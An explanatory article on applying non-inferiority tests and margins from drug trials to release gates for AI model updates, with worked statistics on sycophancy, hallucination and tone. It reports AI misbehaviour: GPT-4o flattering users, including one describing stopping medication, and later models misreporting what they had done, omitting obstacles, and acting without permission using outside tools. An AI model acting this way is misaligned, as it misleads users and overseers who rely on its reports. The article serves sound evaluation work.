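# Non-inferiority testing and tolerance margins for behavioral regressions in AI model updates

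## Why AI companies need a test for "no worse"

A behavioral regression is a change for the worse in how an AI model treats its users after an update. The updated model may flatter people more (sycophancy), state falsehoods as fact more often (hallucination), or adopt a cold or gushing tone. These changes can accompany gains in mathematics or coding, so a developer that tracks only overall quality can miss them. One way to look for regressions before release is non-inferiority testing, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a set amount.

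AI companies already test their updates in several ways. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had gone through all of its usual checks, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become conspicuously sycophantic.

### How OpenAI updates a chat model

Developers keep changing the large language models behind their chat products. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on the April release, reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024.

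Each update involves a new round of post-training. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies written by people and by existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring replies more often. OpenAI chooses these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

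The weights on those signals matter as much as the signals do. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on a signal for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply scores higher on the main signal alone. If the approval signal is added at equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3, so training now pushes the model toward flattery, even if nobody wanted that. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval has more than 60% of the main signal's weight.

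An update also combines many changes. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to the training process independently, combines them into a single model, and then evaluates that model. Testing each adjustment separately does not establish how the combined model will behave, because effects that are hard to notice individually can add up. If five adjustments each raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 0.4 percentage points and their effects simply summed, the combined model's rate would rise by 2 points.

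The combined model then goes through several kinds of review. Offline evaluations run it on stored sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers talk to it and judge whether it feels right in use, which people at OpenAI informally call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could get direct help in doing harm, but also how the model answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Finally, the company runs an A/B test that gives a small group of users the new model while others keep the old one, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

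In April 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI was also extending its tests of hallucination and deception, but it used those more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined candidate improvements in how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback signal probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

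The offline evaluations generally looked good, including the ones on behavior, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then chose to rely on the favorable numbers over a few people's unease, and later said this was the wrong call. Nobody had quantified the doubts so they could be weighed against the A/B result, and the company had no rule for how such doubts should affect a launch.

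OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects what users had reported in the meantime. ChatGPT had praised a joke business idea for selling excrement on a stick. When another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly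 users at the time.

It is unclear how much of the change the reward signals explain. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If he is right, the system message was part of the cause. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification of them. The evidence that OpenAI's checks failed is stronger than the evidence about what went wrong in training, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an account that made it look bad.

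An A/B test with ten times as many users would not have helped much. It would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, and they did like it. But people can prefer answers that are not good for them. A Georgetown Law brief cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, another AI developer, which found that models trained to predict human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Sycophancy was also measurable, since the same brief lists two public collections of test prompts for it.

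### OpenAI's commitment, and what followed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treating behavior issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns". It acknowledged that it could not yet measure these issues perfectly, but said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. Such a check is a release gate, a test that a model must pass before it is released.

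The clearest use of a behavioral gate since then came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) traced the decision to two evaluations, one for each fault. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

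Routine updates now also get more public scrutiny. In 2025 OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update, and it later admitted that the release notes said too little. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two models, has sections on hallucinations and on deceptive interactions with users.

It is harder to tell what the bar is. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase that appears in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The phrase suggests a fixed standard, whereas Jain compared the model with its predecessor. A model can be worse than its predecessor and still clear a fixed bar, or improve on a bad predecessor and still fall short. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles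 when reporting its work, according to the company's own safety report, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So OpenAI tolerates some measured worsening. That may be quite reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell from these two decisions how much worsening it will accept.

A practical reason to set the limit before the results come in is that commercial pressure can shift a limit set afterwards. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release loses customers and that rivals have every incentive to take advantage of the delay. Jackson concludes that governments should decide which models are safe to release, but the reason for setting the limit first applies whoever decides.

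### What "block if it is worse" leaves open

To turn the commitment into a rule, a developer has to compare the model people use now (the current model) with the updated model that would replace it (the candidate). It must then define "worse" and decide how much worse is too much and how often it will accept being wrong. OpenAI gave no numbers for any of this in its two 2025 statements. The reviews and A/B tests it described there are established practice at the company, but the method for setting the missing numbers in advance comes from medicine.

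"Worse" is hard to define, partly because the behaviors in question have no sharp definition. Under the Model Spec, as Georgetown Law quotes it, the model should not change the factual content of an answer to suit how a user phrases the question. A tester can check that fairly directly by asking the same question in two ways. The Model Spec also calls for the model to act as a firm sounding board on subjective matters and not "a sponge that doles out praise". This is harder to check, because a reply that opens with two warm sentences and then lists four serious problems with a business plan could fit either description.

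A person or another language model therefore has to grade each reply, and two graders with the same instructions will disagree about some replies. If a developer replaces a lenient grader with a strict one between two tests, the count of sycophantic replies goes up even though neither model has changed.

The count depends just as heavily on the prompts. A model has much more opportunity to flatter people who announce that they have quit their medication than people who ask it to convert miles into kilometers. The same model could look nearly faultless on one set of prompts and alarming on another, so a sycophancy figure can be interpreted only alongside the prompts and definition used to produce it.

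Once the developer has fixed the definition, the grader and the prompts, it can measure the behavior rate, which is the share of replies in which the bad behavior occurs. If the grader flags 50 of 1,000 replies from the current model, the observed rate is 5%. Suppose that 5% is also the true rate, and that the developer decides a rise of 2 percentage points would be too much. That decision depends partly on how widely the model is used. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week of the kind the prompts represent, a rise from 5% to 7% would increase the number of sycophantic conversations from 25 million to 35 million a week.

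But the developer can only estimate the true rate from a sample of prompts, and a chat model usually varies its reply when it gets the same prompt twice. The chance difference between the observed rate and the true rate is called sampling error. If the true rate is 5% and the developer tests 200 prompts, the expected number of sycophantic replies is 10, but about 19 in 20 such tests would find between 4 and 16. One run could show a rate of 2% and the next a rate of 8% with no change in the model.

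This error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Its usual measure is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p on n independent prompts. For a rate of 5% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many prompts.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to put a range around the observed rate. The common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so 50 sycophantic replies in 1,000 give an interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if a developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a careless grader or a badly chosen set of prompts.

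For a release decision, the developer needs an interval for the difference between the two models, which is wider than the interval for either rate alone because both rates have sampling error. Suppose the candidate gives 55 sycophantic replies on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, against the current model's 50. The observed rise is only half a percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. The results are therefore compatible with a candidate that flatters users a little less than the current model or one that flatters them 50% more often.

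## How a non-inferiority test works

In the earlier example, the current model gave 50 sycophantic replies in 1,000 and the candidate gave 55 in 1,000. A developer could release the candidate unless the data show that it is worse, or hold it back unless the data show that it is not much worse. Non-inferiority testing follows the second rule. In this example, the developer would release the candidate under the first rule but hold it back under the second.

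### Reversing the null hypothesis

Let d be the candidate's behavior rate minus the current model's, so a positive d means the candidate is worse. The observed d is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. People comparing two models usually assume that there is no difference:

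H₀: d = 0

The observed difference is half a standard error from zero. Two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much in about 62% of tests, so the developer has no grounds to reject the assumption that the rates are equal.

For a non-inferiority test, the developer first chooses a margin, M, which is the largest increase in the behavior rate that it will still count as "no worse". The null hypothesis is then that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, and the alternative is that it is not:

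H₀: d ≥ M

H₁: d < M

Suppose the margin M is 2 points. The observed difference is 1.5 points below it, or about 1.5 standard errors. If the true rise were exactly 2 points, about 7% of tests would still produce a result at least this favorable. Medical researchers usually require 2.5% or less to reject the null hypothesis, so this candidate does not pass.

The reversal matters most when there is little data. If a developer tests each model on only 10 prompts, it will rarely find a significant difference, so nearly every candidate passes under the usual null hypothesis. Under the non-inferiority null hypothesis, a properly calculated test would block nearly all of them, because the developer must now show that the candidate is not worse by more than the margin, and 10 prompts are rarely enough to show that.

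In an ordinary medical trial, the difference that investigators hope to find helps them choose a sample size but plays no formal part in the analysis, as *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin is used both to choose the sample size and to analyze the data. The candidate above therefore fails with a margin of 2 points but would pass with a margin of 3 on the same data.

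### The decision rule and its errors

In practice, the candidate passes if the upper limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for d is below the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this rule in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), its guidance for drug makers. In the example, the upper limit is 2.5 points, above the 2-point margin, so the candidate does not pass. If the same rates had come from 4,000 prompts per model, the interval would run from −0.5 to 1.5 points and the candidate would pass.

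A false pass, which statisticians call a type I error, occurs when the test declares a candidate non-inferior even though its true loss is at least the margin. A candidate whose true d is exactly 2 points, the margin, passes only if the upper limit of its 95% interval falls below that true value. The interval misses the true value in about 5% of tests, and in half of those it lies entirely below it. This candidate therefore passes about 2.5% of the time, and a worse one passes less often.

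A false block, or type II error, is a failure to pass a candidate whose true loss is below the margin. The developer does not set this error rate directly, because it depends on the number of prompts and the candidate's true loss. It is usually expressed through power, the probability that a candidate with a given true difference will pass. With a current rate of 5%, a 2-point margin and 1,000 prompts per model, a candidate as sycophantic as the current model has only about a 54% chance of passing. A candidate truly 1 point worse has a 16% chance, even though the developer decided beforehand that it could accept a 1-point loss.

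Drug trials usually aim for power of 80% to 90%, according to *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, an international guideline published by Japan's drug regulator, PMDA. If researchers calculate the sample size for a true difference of zero, the trial will be too small to reach that power when the treatment is slightly worse, according to the guideline. The same applies to testing an updated model whose makers expect a small, tolerable loss.

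### What the interval can show

A new model can pass or fail the test in several ways. In the table below, a developer tests each model on 10,000 separate prompts, the current model gives 500 sycophantic replies, and the margin is 2 percentage points.

| Candidate's sycophantic replies | Observed d (points) | 95% interval (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Passes and is better |
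| 520 | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 | Passes, with no measurable difference |
| 600 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Passes, though measurably worse |
| 680 | +1.8 | +1.1 to +2.5 | Inconclusive, so does not pass |
| 800 | +3.0 | +2.3 to +3.7 | Shown to be worse than the margin |

The candidate with 600 sycophantic replies passes even though it is almost certainly worse than the current model. Schumi and Wittes point out that a treatment can be both "non-inferior" and "inferior", because "non-inferior" means not worse by as much as the margin, while "inferior" means worse by any amount. If a rise of 1 point seems unacceptable, the developer should have chosen a smaller margin.

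This also happens with real models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a version that handles some intermediate values at lower precision to save computing resources. The modified version's accuracy was 0.29 points lower over 20,282 benchmark questions, and their test of no difference found this loss statistically significant. Their standard error of 0.14 points gives a 95% interval for the loss of roughly 0.02 to 0.56 points, so the same version would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. A test of no difference can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, because with enough questions it will detect losses too small to matter.

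An inconclusive result blocks the candidate even though the test has not shown that its loss exceeds the margin. In the table, the candidate with 680 sycophantic replies is measurably worse than the current model, but its true loss could lie on either side of the margin. In the original test of 1,000 prompts per model, it was unclear even whether the candidate was better or worse than the current model. The developer may respond with a larger test, but it cannot simply keep adding prompts and rechecking until the candidate passes, because every check is another chance for a false pass.

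If the whole interval lies above the margin, the developer has good evidence that the regression is larger than the margin allows. More testing is unlikely to help, so the developer needs to change the model.

### Superiority and equivalence

A superiority test uses zero in place of the margin, so the candidate passes only if the whole interval lies below zero, as it does for the candidate with 400 sycophantic replies. A superiority test would be too strict for most behaviors in most updates. A model that is much better at coding and no more sycophantic than before may be worth releasing, but it could not reliably pass a superiority test on sycophancy.

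The developer can test for non-inferiority and then for superiority using the same confidence interval without raising the error rate. If the true loss is at least the margin, the developer can make a false claim only if the update wrongly passes the non-inferiority test, which has a probability of at most 2.5%. If the true loss is smaller than the margin but not below zero, passing is correct and only the superiority claim can be false, also with a probability of at most 2.5%. Schumi and Wittes add that researchers may also test for non-inferiority after a superiority test fails, but only if they chose the margin beforehand.

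An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between −M and +M, which amounts to passing two one-sided tests. Drug companies use it to show that a generic drug behaves like the original, because an effect that is too strong is as unwelcome as one that is too weak. It is the wrong test for a behavior that is always bad, because it also rejects large improvements. With a 2-point margin, a candidate that cut sycophancy from 5% to 2% would fail.

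The error rates these tests allow also vary. Schumi and Wittes report that equivalence trials typically use 90% intervals, which allow a 5% error rate in each direction. The draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses 95% intervals for both non-inferiority and equivalence tests.

### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

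AI companies often report a test of no difference as though it tested for non-inferiority. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which the FDA also publishes, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude non-inferiority from a nonsignificant result on a test of no difference. Such a result may mean that the two models are alike, or that the tester used too few prompts to detect a difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for two models released in August, is a clear example. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous production model, on difficult prompts adapted from real use. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably" in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content, and defined "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference".

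In the extremism category, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies to 94.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.6%. The table does not give the number of prompts, but we can infer that it was probably 53, the smallest number that could produce every score in the extremism row after rounding. If so, GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 3 prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 5.

The failure rate rose by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −6.3 to +13.8 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The interval includes zero, so OpenAI was right that the difference was not significant, but it also includes an increase of 13 points. OpenAI has not published a margin for this behavior, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. If OpenAI used 106 prompts instead and the scores were the same, the upper limit would still be about 10.9 points.

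The test was also very lenient. By the same rough method, GPT-5.6 Sol could have failed on 9 prompts, three times as many as its predecessor, without the difference being statistically significant.

None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse on extremism. A gap of two replies could easily be chance, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also explained what it meant by "comparably", but readers are likely to take the word as a finding that the models are similar, and 53 prompts are too few to support that.

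OpenAI has kept this convention, noting in the image input section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". The card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get around a model's safety training. Confidence intervals for the difference between models on the other tests would let readers apply their own margins.

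The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited claims in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation that compressed models were equivalent to their originals. None of the 16 eligible claims had a numerical margin set in advance, and 5 had too little information for any numerical check. Singh concluded only that readers could not verify the claims, not that they were false.

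Some researchers have begun to use non-inferiority tests on AI models. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares the accuracy of decision models using a 2-point margin fixed in advance and the 95% interval rule described above. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version of the test for a candidate model that is cheaper or simpler than the one it would replace. These are research methods, and the OpenAI cards show that a major developer's release reports still rely on tests of no difference.

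### Intervals for small samples

The interval of −6.3 to +13.8 is approximate because the formula behind it works poorly with few prompts or few failures. In the extreme case where neither model fails on any of 53 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The candidate then passes at any margin, even though 53 replies without a failure are not enough evidence to justify that.

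A score interval avoids this problem. For each possible value of d, the tester calculates the standard error that would apply if that value were true, and keeps the value if the data are compatible with it. Newcombe's method, a common shortcut, combines score intervals for the two rates. With no failures in 53 prompts for either model, it gives an interval from −6.8 to +6.8 points. For the extremism result, it gives −7.3 to +15.2 points, somewhat wider than the rough interval.

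An exact interval uses the binomial probabilities of the possible counts instead of a bell-curve approximation. It keeps the error rate at or below the stated level even in very small samples. However, it is usually wider, so the developer will block more good candidates.

OpenAI probably gave both models the same prompts. If so, the results are paired, and Newcombe's interval for independent samples is not quite right either. The most favorable case for GPT-5.6 Sol is that it failed on the same 3 prompts as its predecessor and on 2 others. A rough paired interval would then have an upper limit of about 8.9 points, still well above 5.

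For paired data, researchers often use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where the two models' results differ. In its usual form it tests whether d is zero, so it cannot show non-inferiority. A paired score test can compare d with a margin instead. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies this test with a 3-point margin to coding models compressed to different degrees, on 542 tasks.

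### Where the method came from

Medical researchers usually run non-inferiority trials because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. When an established drug prevents death or irreversible injury, researchers cannot withhold it from some patients to test a new drug, so they compare the new drug with the established one. If the new drug is only slightly worse, and the established drug is known to be much better than a placebo, then the new drug must also be better than a placebo.

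The whole purpose of a non-inferiority drug trial is often to show indirectly that the new drug is effective. The FDA stresses that a successful result shows this, not that the new drug is as effective as the established one. The margin in these trials therefore depends on how much benefit the established drug provides.

An AI developer does not need to show that its candidate model is better than no model, so a closer medical parallel is what the EMA calls non-inferior safety, where researchers try to show that a new treatment does not raise the risk of a harmful side effect by an unacceptable amount. The FDA's guidance explicitly excludes safety comparisons. A developer can therefore take the hypotheses and the decision rule from medicine, but it needs its own reasons for the size of the margin.

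Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Poor measurement tends to hide a drug's real benefit in a superiority trial, which hurts the company that sells it, but can hide a real loss in a non-inferiority trial, which helps the company. Similarly, a grader that misses most flattery would help a sycophantic candidate model pass. Given this risk, the EMA does not automatically approve a drug that passes. It also examines the drug's overall benefits and risks, and how well the researchers planned, ran and analyzed the trial.

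## Turning sycophancy, hallucination and tone into rates

The calculations so far started from a count, such as 50 sycophantic replies in 1,000. To get that count, a developer has to choose the prompts, define a sycophantic reply, and decide how to treat a reply that breaks off halfway. Each of these choices can change the test result for the same two models from pass to fail, so the developer should make them before seeing any results.

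### The estimand

Medical researchers face the same problem. In a painkiller trial, some patients will stop taking the drug and take something else. Researchers who include those patients' later pain scores are measuring a different effect from researchers who leave them out, and they may reach different conclusions from the same data. ICH, the council through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, addresses this in its guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline asks researchers to specify the exact quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they design the trial.

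A trial's estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome for each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. It also covers "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Anyone testing a language model also has to specify the unit being counted, which in a trial is usually the patient. AI companies make these choices, at least implicitly, whenever they build an evaluation, but the practice of writing them down in advance as one specification comes from medicine.

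| Part of the estimand | Drug trial | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | New and established drug, with doses | Candidate and current model, with the system prompt and settings users will get |
| Population | Patients with the disease | Requests for feedback on the user's own plans, sampled from recent traffic |
| Outcome | Heart attack within a year | The reply endorses the plan without naming its most serious problem |
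| Unit | Patient | One reply per prompt |
| Intercurrent events | Patient stops taking the drug | Refusals stay in the total and also have their own test; replies that hit the test's length limit get a rerun |
| Summary | Difference in risk | Candidate's rate minus current model's rate (d) |

### Settings, refusals and cut-off replies

The test settings determine whether the results describe the model or the product. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there. On hard prompts about sexual content, 91.4% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 97.0% for its predecessor. The model alone would fail a test with a 2-point margin, but the product might pass because ChatGPT has an extra safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching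 users. The system prompt can also affect the result. If a system message helped cause the sycophancy of April 2025, a test without that message would have missed part of the problem.

Refusals are harder to handle because errors per question and errors per attempt can rank two models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. The fast chat model, gpt-5-main, was right on 46% of questions and wrong on 47%. A very small model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, was right on 11% and wrong on 31%. The small model made fewer errors per question, but it attempted only 42% of the questions, compared with 93% for gpt-5-main, and about 74% of its attempts were wrong, compared with 51%. Neither model is a realistic replacement for the other, but an update that changes how often a model declines to answer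 can produce the same reversal.

Neither errors per attempt nor errors per question is a fully satisfactory measure. ICH warns against comparing groups of patients defined by what happened to them after treatment began, because the groups may differ in other ways. Errors per attempt has this flaw, since each model's refusals determine which questions are counted. Errors per question keeps the questions the same, but a model that refused everything would score perfectly. One solution is to keep every question in the total and test unnecessary refusals separately, with their own margin. Another is to count a refusal as a failure, much as a trial may count a patient who stops a drug because of side effects as a treatment failure.

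Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was about the same. A test that counted wrong answers would therefore show a regression, while a test of the net score would show almost no change.

Cut-off replies can make a result impossible to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested how 15 models respond to questions they probably cannot answer. A third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke off mid-sentence, and its rank could be anywhere from sixth to fifteenth depending on how those answers were treated. The researchers excluded the model from the main analysis, using a rule for spotting cut-off answers that they had fixed before looking at the scores.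 A developer cannot exclude its own candidate, but if the test's length limit caused the cut-offs, it can raise the limit and rerun the prompts. If users will get cut-off replies too, those replies belong in the count.

The choice of unit can also change which of two results looks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacker made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With extended reasoning, 0.93% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 9 scenarios. Without it, 1.01% of attempts succeeded, but in only 7 scenarios. Extended reasoning therefore looks better when counting attempts and worse when counting scenarios, though both differences are far too small to matter.

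### Three kinds of sycophancy

Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear "rather than what is true and helpful". At least three behaviors fit that description, and each needs its own definition of a countable event.

The easiest form of sycophancy to define is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence. A model that starts with more correct answers has more to abandon, so the developer should supply the same correct first answer to both models. MASK, a public test that Anthropic uses, instead records a model's stated belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 contradicted its stated belief on 3.1% of 904 prompts, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

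Excessive praise is harder to define because the grader needs to know how good the work is. A developer could use essays that teachers have already marked and count a reply as sycophantic if it rates an essay at least two grades above the teacher's mark. It could also submit each essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and count how often the essay gets a higher rating when presented as the user's.

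The third behavior is validating a harmful plan, such as stopping medication or quitting a job with no savings. A reply might count as an event if it endorses the plan without stating its main risk. Supportive language alone would not count, since a kind reply can still include advice to call a doctor.

A single combined sycophancy rate can hide a regression in the most serious behavior it covers. Suppose the current model gives in to the user on a factual point in 2% of conversations, praises too much in 2% and validates a harmful plan in 1%, with no overlap. The candidate's rates are 1%, 1% and 2.5%, also with no overlap. The combined rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, so the candidate would pass a non-inferiority test given enough prompts, even though it validates harmful plans two and a half times as often.

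*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's largest published measurement of sycophancy in real use, combined four criteria in its definition. Researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

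When rates differ this much between topics, the mix of prompts can determine whether a candidate passes. Suppose the current model is sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and 7% of others, while the candidate's rates are 12.5% and 12%. In Anthropic's mix of topics, the overall rate rises from about 9.2% to 12.1%, which exceeds a 2-point margin, so the candidate fails. In a test set with equal numbers of relationship and other conversations, the rate falls from 16% to about 12.3%, and the candidate passes.

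In OpenAI's tests on stored conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. The score reflects the level of sycophancy and may not be a share of replies. OpenAI had also used such a score as a reward in training, which makes the improvement less convincing. Early A/B tests in live use are better evidence. In a random sample of replies from those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users.

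Those last figures are relative changes, and OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 69% fall could be from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. The choice between absolute and relative change also matters for regressions. A rise from 5% to 6.5% is within a margin of 2 percentage points, but it is a 30% relative increase and would fail a rule that allows at most 20%.

### Wrong claims and wrong replies

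What counts as a hallucination is fairly clear, and the main difficulty is choosing whether to count claims or replies. OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim, using a grading model with web access to find errors. It tests three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that call for many facts, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The size of an improvement can depend on the prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two August models, cut error rates by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

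The two measures can disagree when a candidate writes longer replies. If a reply contains k claims and each is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the reply contains at least one wrong claim is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A candidate that makes twice as many claims can therefore have a lower error rate per claim but a higher share of replies with at least one wrong claim.

| | Current model | Candidate |
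|---|---|---|
| Claims per reply | 10 | 20 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Wrong claims in 1,000 replies | 200 | 300 |
| Replies with at least one wrong claim | 18.3% | 26.1% |

The candidate's error rate is half a percentage point better per claim and almost 8 points worse per reply. To keep the rate per reply at 18.3% with 20 claims, it would have to cut its rate per claim to about 1%. Errors often cluster, because one mistaken assumption can lead to several wrong claims. If the candidate's 300 wrong claims fell in only 150 replies, its rate per reply would be 15% and it would be better on both measures. The developer has to measure both rates, since it cannot calculate one from the other.

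The reply rate is the safer main measure for a release gate because a model can lower its claim rate by padding. If it adds ten obviously true claims to a reply that already made ten claims, it halves the share of wrong claims without correcting any of them. Padding doesn't lower the reply rate, but saying less can, so the developer also needs to check that replies remain useful. The claim rate is more informative for a model that people mostly use to look up single facts.

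A hallucination rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's share of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, counting both major and minor errors. It also had 44% fewer replies with at least one major error. The figures differ in both the unit and the definition of an error, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

A model can also score higher by writing longer replies. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, graders award points for things a good reply should contain, and a longer reply has more chances to include them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives scores of 62.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.3% for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4's replies averaged 3,311 characters, against 2,676 for GPT-5.2. By August, OpenAI was adjusting these scores for length, deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above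 2,000. Applying that adjustment to the March results gives about 54.8 for GPT-5.4 and 59.3 for GPT-5.2. With a 2-point margin, the unadjusted loss of 0.7 could pass, while the adjusted loss of 4.5 would not.

Adjusting for length changes the question from how good the replies are to how good they would be if both models wrote equally long ones. ICH calls this a hypothetical strategy, and researchers who use one should explain why the hypothetical situation matters. It matters here because a developer could otherwise raise the score by padding replies. But users will read the replies at their actual length, which can itself be a fault. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

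### Tone

Tone has no natural event to count, because warmth and coldness come in degrees. A developer can set a threshold on a rubric, compare average scores, or ask which of two replies is colder.

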